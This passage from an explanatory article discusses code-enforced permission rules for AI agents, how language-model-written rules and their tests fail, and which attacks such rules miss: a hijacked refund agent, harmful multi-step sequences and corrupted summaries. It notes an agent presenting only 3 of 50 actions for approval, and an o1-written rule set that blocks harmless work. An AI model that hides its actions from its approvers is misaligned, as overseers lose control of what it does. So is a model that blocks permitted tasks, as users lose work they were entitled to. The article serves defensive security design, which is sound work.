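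High pass rates on negative tests are weak evidence, because a rule that blocks everything passes all of them. The positive tests in Prose2Policy passed less often. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy attribute this mainly to poor tests for complex policies, such as those with nested or time-based conditions, not to faulty rules.

They also describe four ways in which generated rules go wrong without causing a compilation error:

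- The rule omits an explicit prohibition, which matters if another rule permits the action.
- The rule drops a condition, such as "for their team".
- The rule turns "the assigned nurse" into any nurse.
- The rule doesn't set a default answer, so some systems may allow a request that no rule covers.

The structured system handled seven of eight prohibitions correctly, compared with three for the single prompt. It included all five ownership conditions, such as "their own records", while the single prompt included two. These samples are too small to give reliable rates.

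In the later study, a rule counts as correct if it compiled, met style rules and passed its tests, even if it did not match the original policy. The system also adjusts some tests to fit the rule. It reads the conditions from the generated code, adds any that are missing from the positive test, and changes a negative test if the rule would allow it.

Suppose such a system translates the shop's refund policy but drops the words "to the original payer". The positive test still passes, and the negative tests may also pass because they violate only the amount or date condition. The shop would then have a fully tested rule that allows refunds to anyone. A person who wrote the four MC/DC tests from the original policy would find the mistake with test 3. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy acknowledge that the rule and its tests can share errors, and they plan to generate the tests separately.

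Wang and colleagues found other errors when they had OpenAI's o1 model write AgentSpec rules. To prevent dangerous spills, its rules banned all pouring, which also stopped the agent from watering a houseplant. About 96% of the actions flagged by its household rules were unsafe, but the rules missed 29% of unsafe actions.

### What the rules leave out

Rules on tool calls don't stop a chatbot from giving a harmful answer. Hayum and colleagues point out that an attacker can also corrupt an agent's summary of a report without breaking any rule that a program can check. They recommend that people review such text before the agent acts on it. Classmethod's *[Update] Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy now supports Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2026) reports that customers can now combine AWS's policy engine with its content filters, Guardrails. But content filters can misjudge meaning, so they need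 the same adversarial testing as a model.

An attacker may also misuse an action the rules permit. A customer who received a parcel can claim it never arrived and persuade the agent to refund $80. The amount, payer and date are all valid. Shi and colleagues excluded such attacks from Progent's scope and left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a particular hotel. They argue that someone who controls the hotel listings could falsify them, and that a person couldn't detect this either. That is a reasonable limit for a permission system, but a company still has to deal with the fraud.

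Harmless steps can add up to a harmful sequence. Ten refunds of $100 on a single $100 order all satisfy the shop's rule, because it applies to one request at a time. The shop could add a fourth condition that total refunds on an order can't exceed what the customer paid, but other software would have to supply the total because Cedar doesn't keep one. MC/DC would then take five tests and exhaustive testing 16. The shop would also need to test that two simultaneous requests can't both use the same remaining balance. For rules about the order of events, CaMeLoT combines CaMeL with temporal logic, a notation for stating what must happen before or after something else.

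### Does the testing problem shrink or move?

AWS argues that the approach works at scale only if people can reason about the rules more easily than about the agent, as they clearly can with the refund rule. The National Academies similarly recommend isolating components that nobody can readily evaluate and giving them as few privileges as possible. Hayum and colleagues say that developers can exhaustively test the decisions of traditional software, unlike those of agents. This is untrue of most software, but it is true of a rule with three conditions.

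The opposing view is that enforcing boundaries in code moves the difficulty into writing the rules. The National Academies also say that security policies and specifications are hard to develop. Hayum and colleagues warn that CaMeL depends on people writing correct and comprehensive policies, and that most users won't make the effort. They want developers and organisations to supply safe defaults.

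The answer depends on how varied the agent's work is. With the fourth condition, a shop with $200,000 in orders from the last 30 days can calculate that a hijacked agent could refund at most that amount, all of it to people who had paid. No number of failed test attacks on the model would establish such a limit. The shop still has to test what the agent tells customers, but it no longer has to rely on the model's judgment to prevent larger losses.

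A general office assistant is harder to confine because each task needs different permissions. If a language model writes the rules, testers have to attack that model too. If a person approves each new permission, security depends on that person's attention. AWS warns of approval fatigue. Hayum and colleagues describe an illusion of oversight in which an agent takes 50 actions but presents only three for approval.
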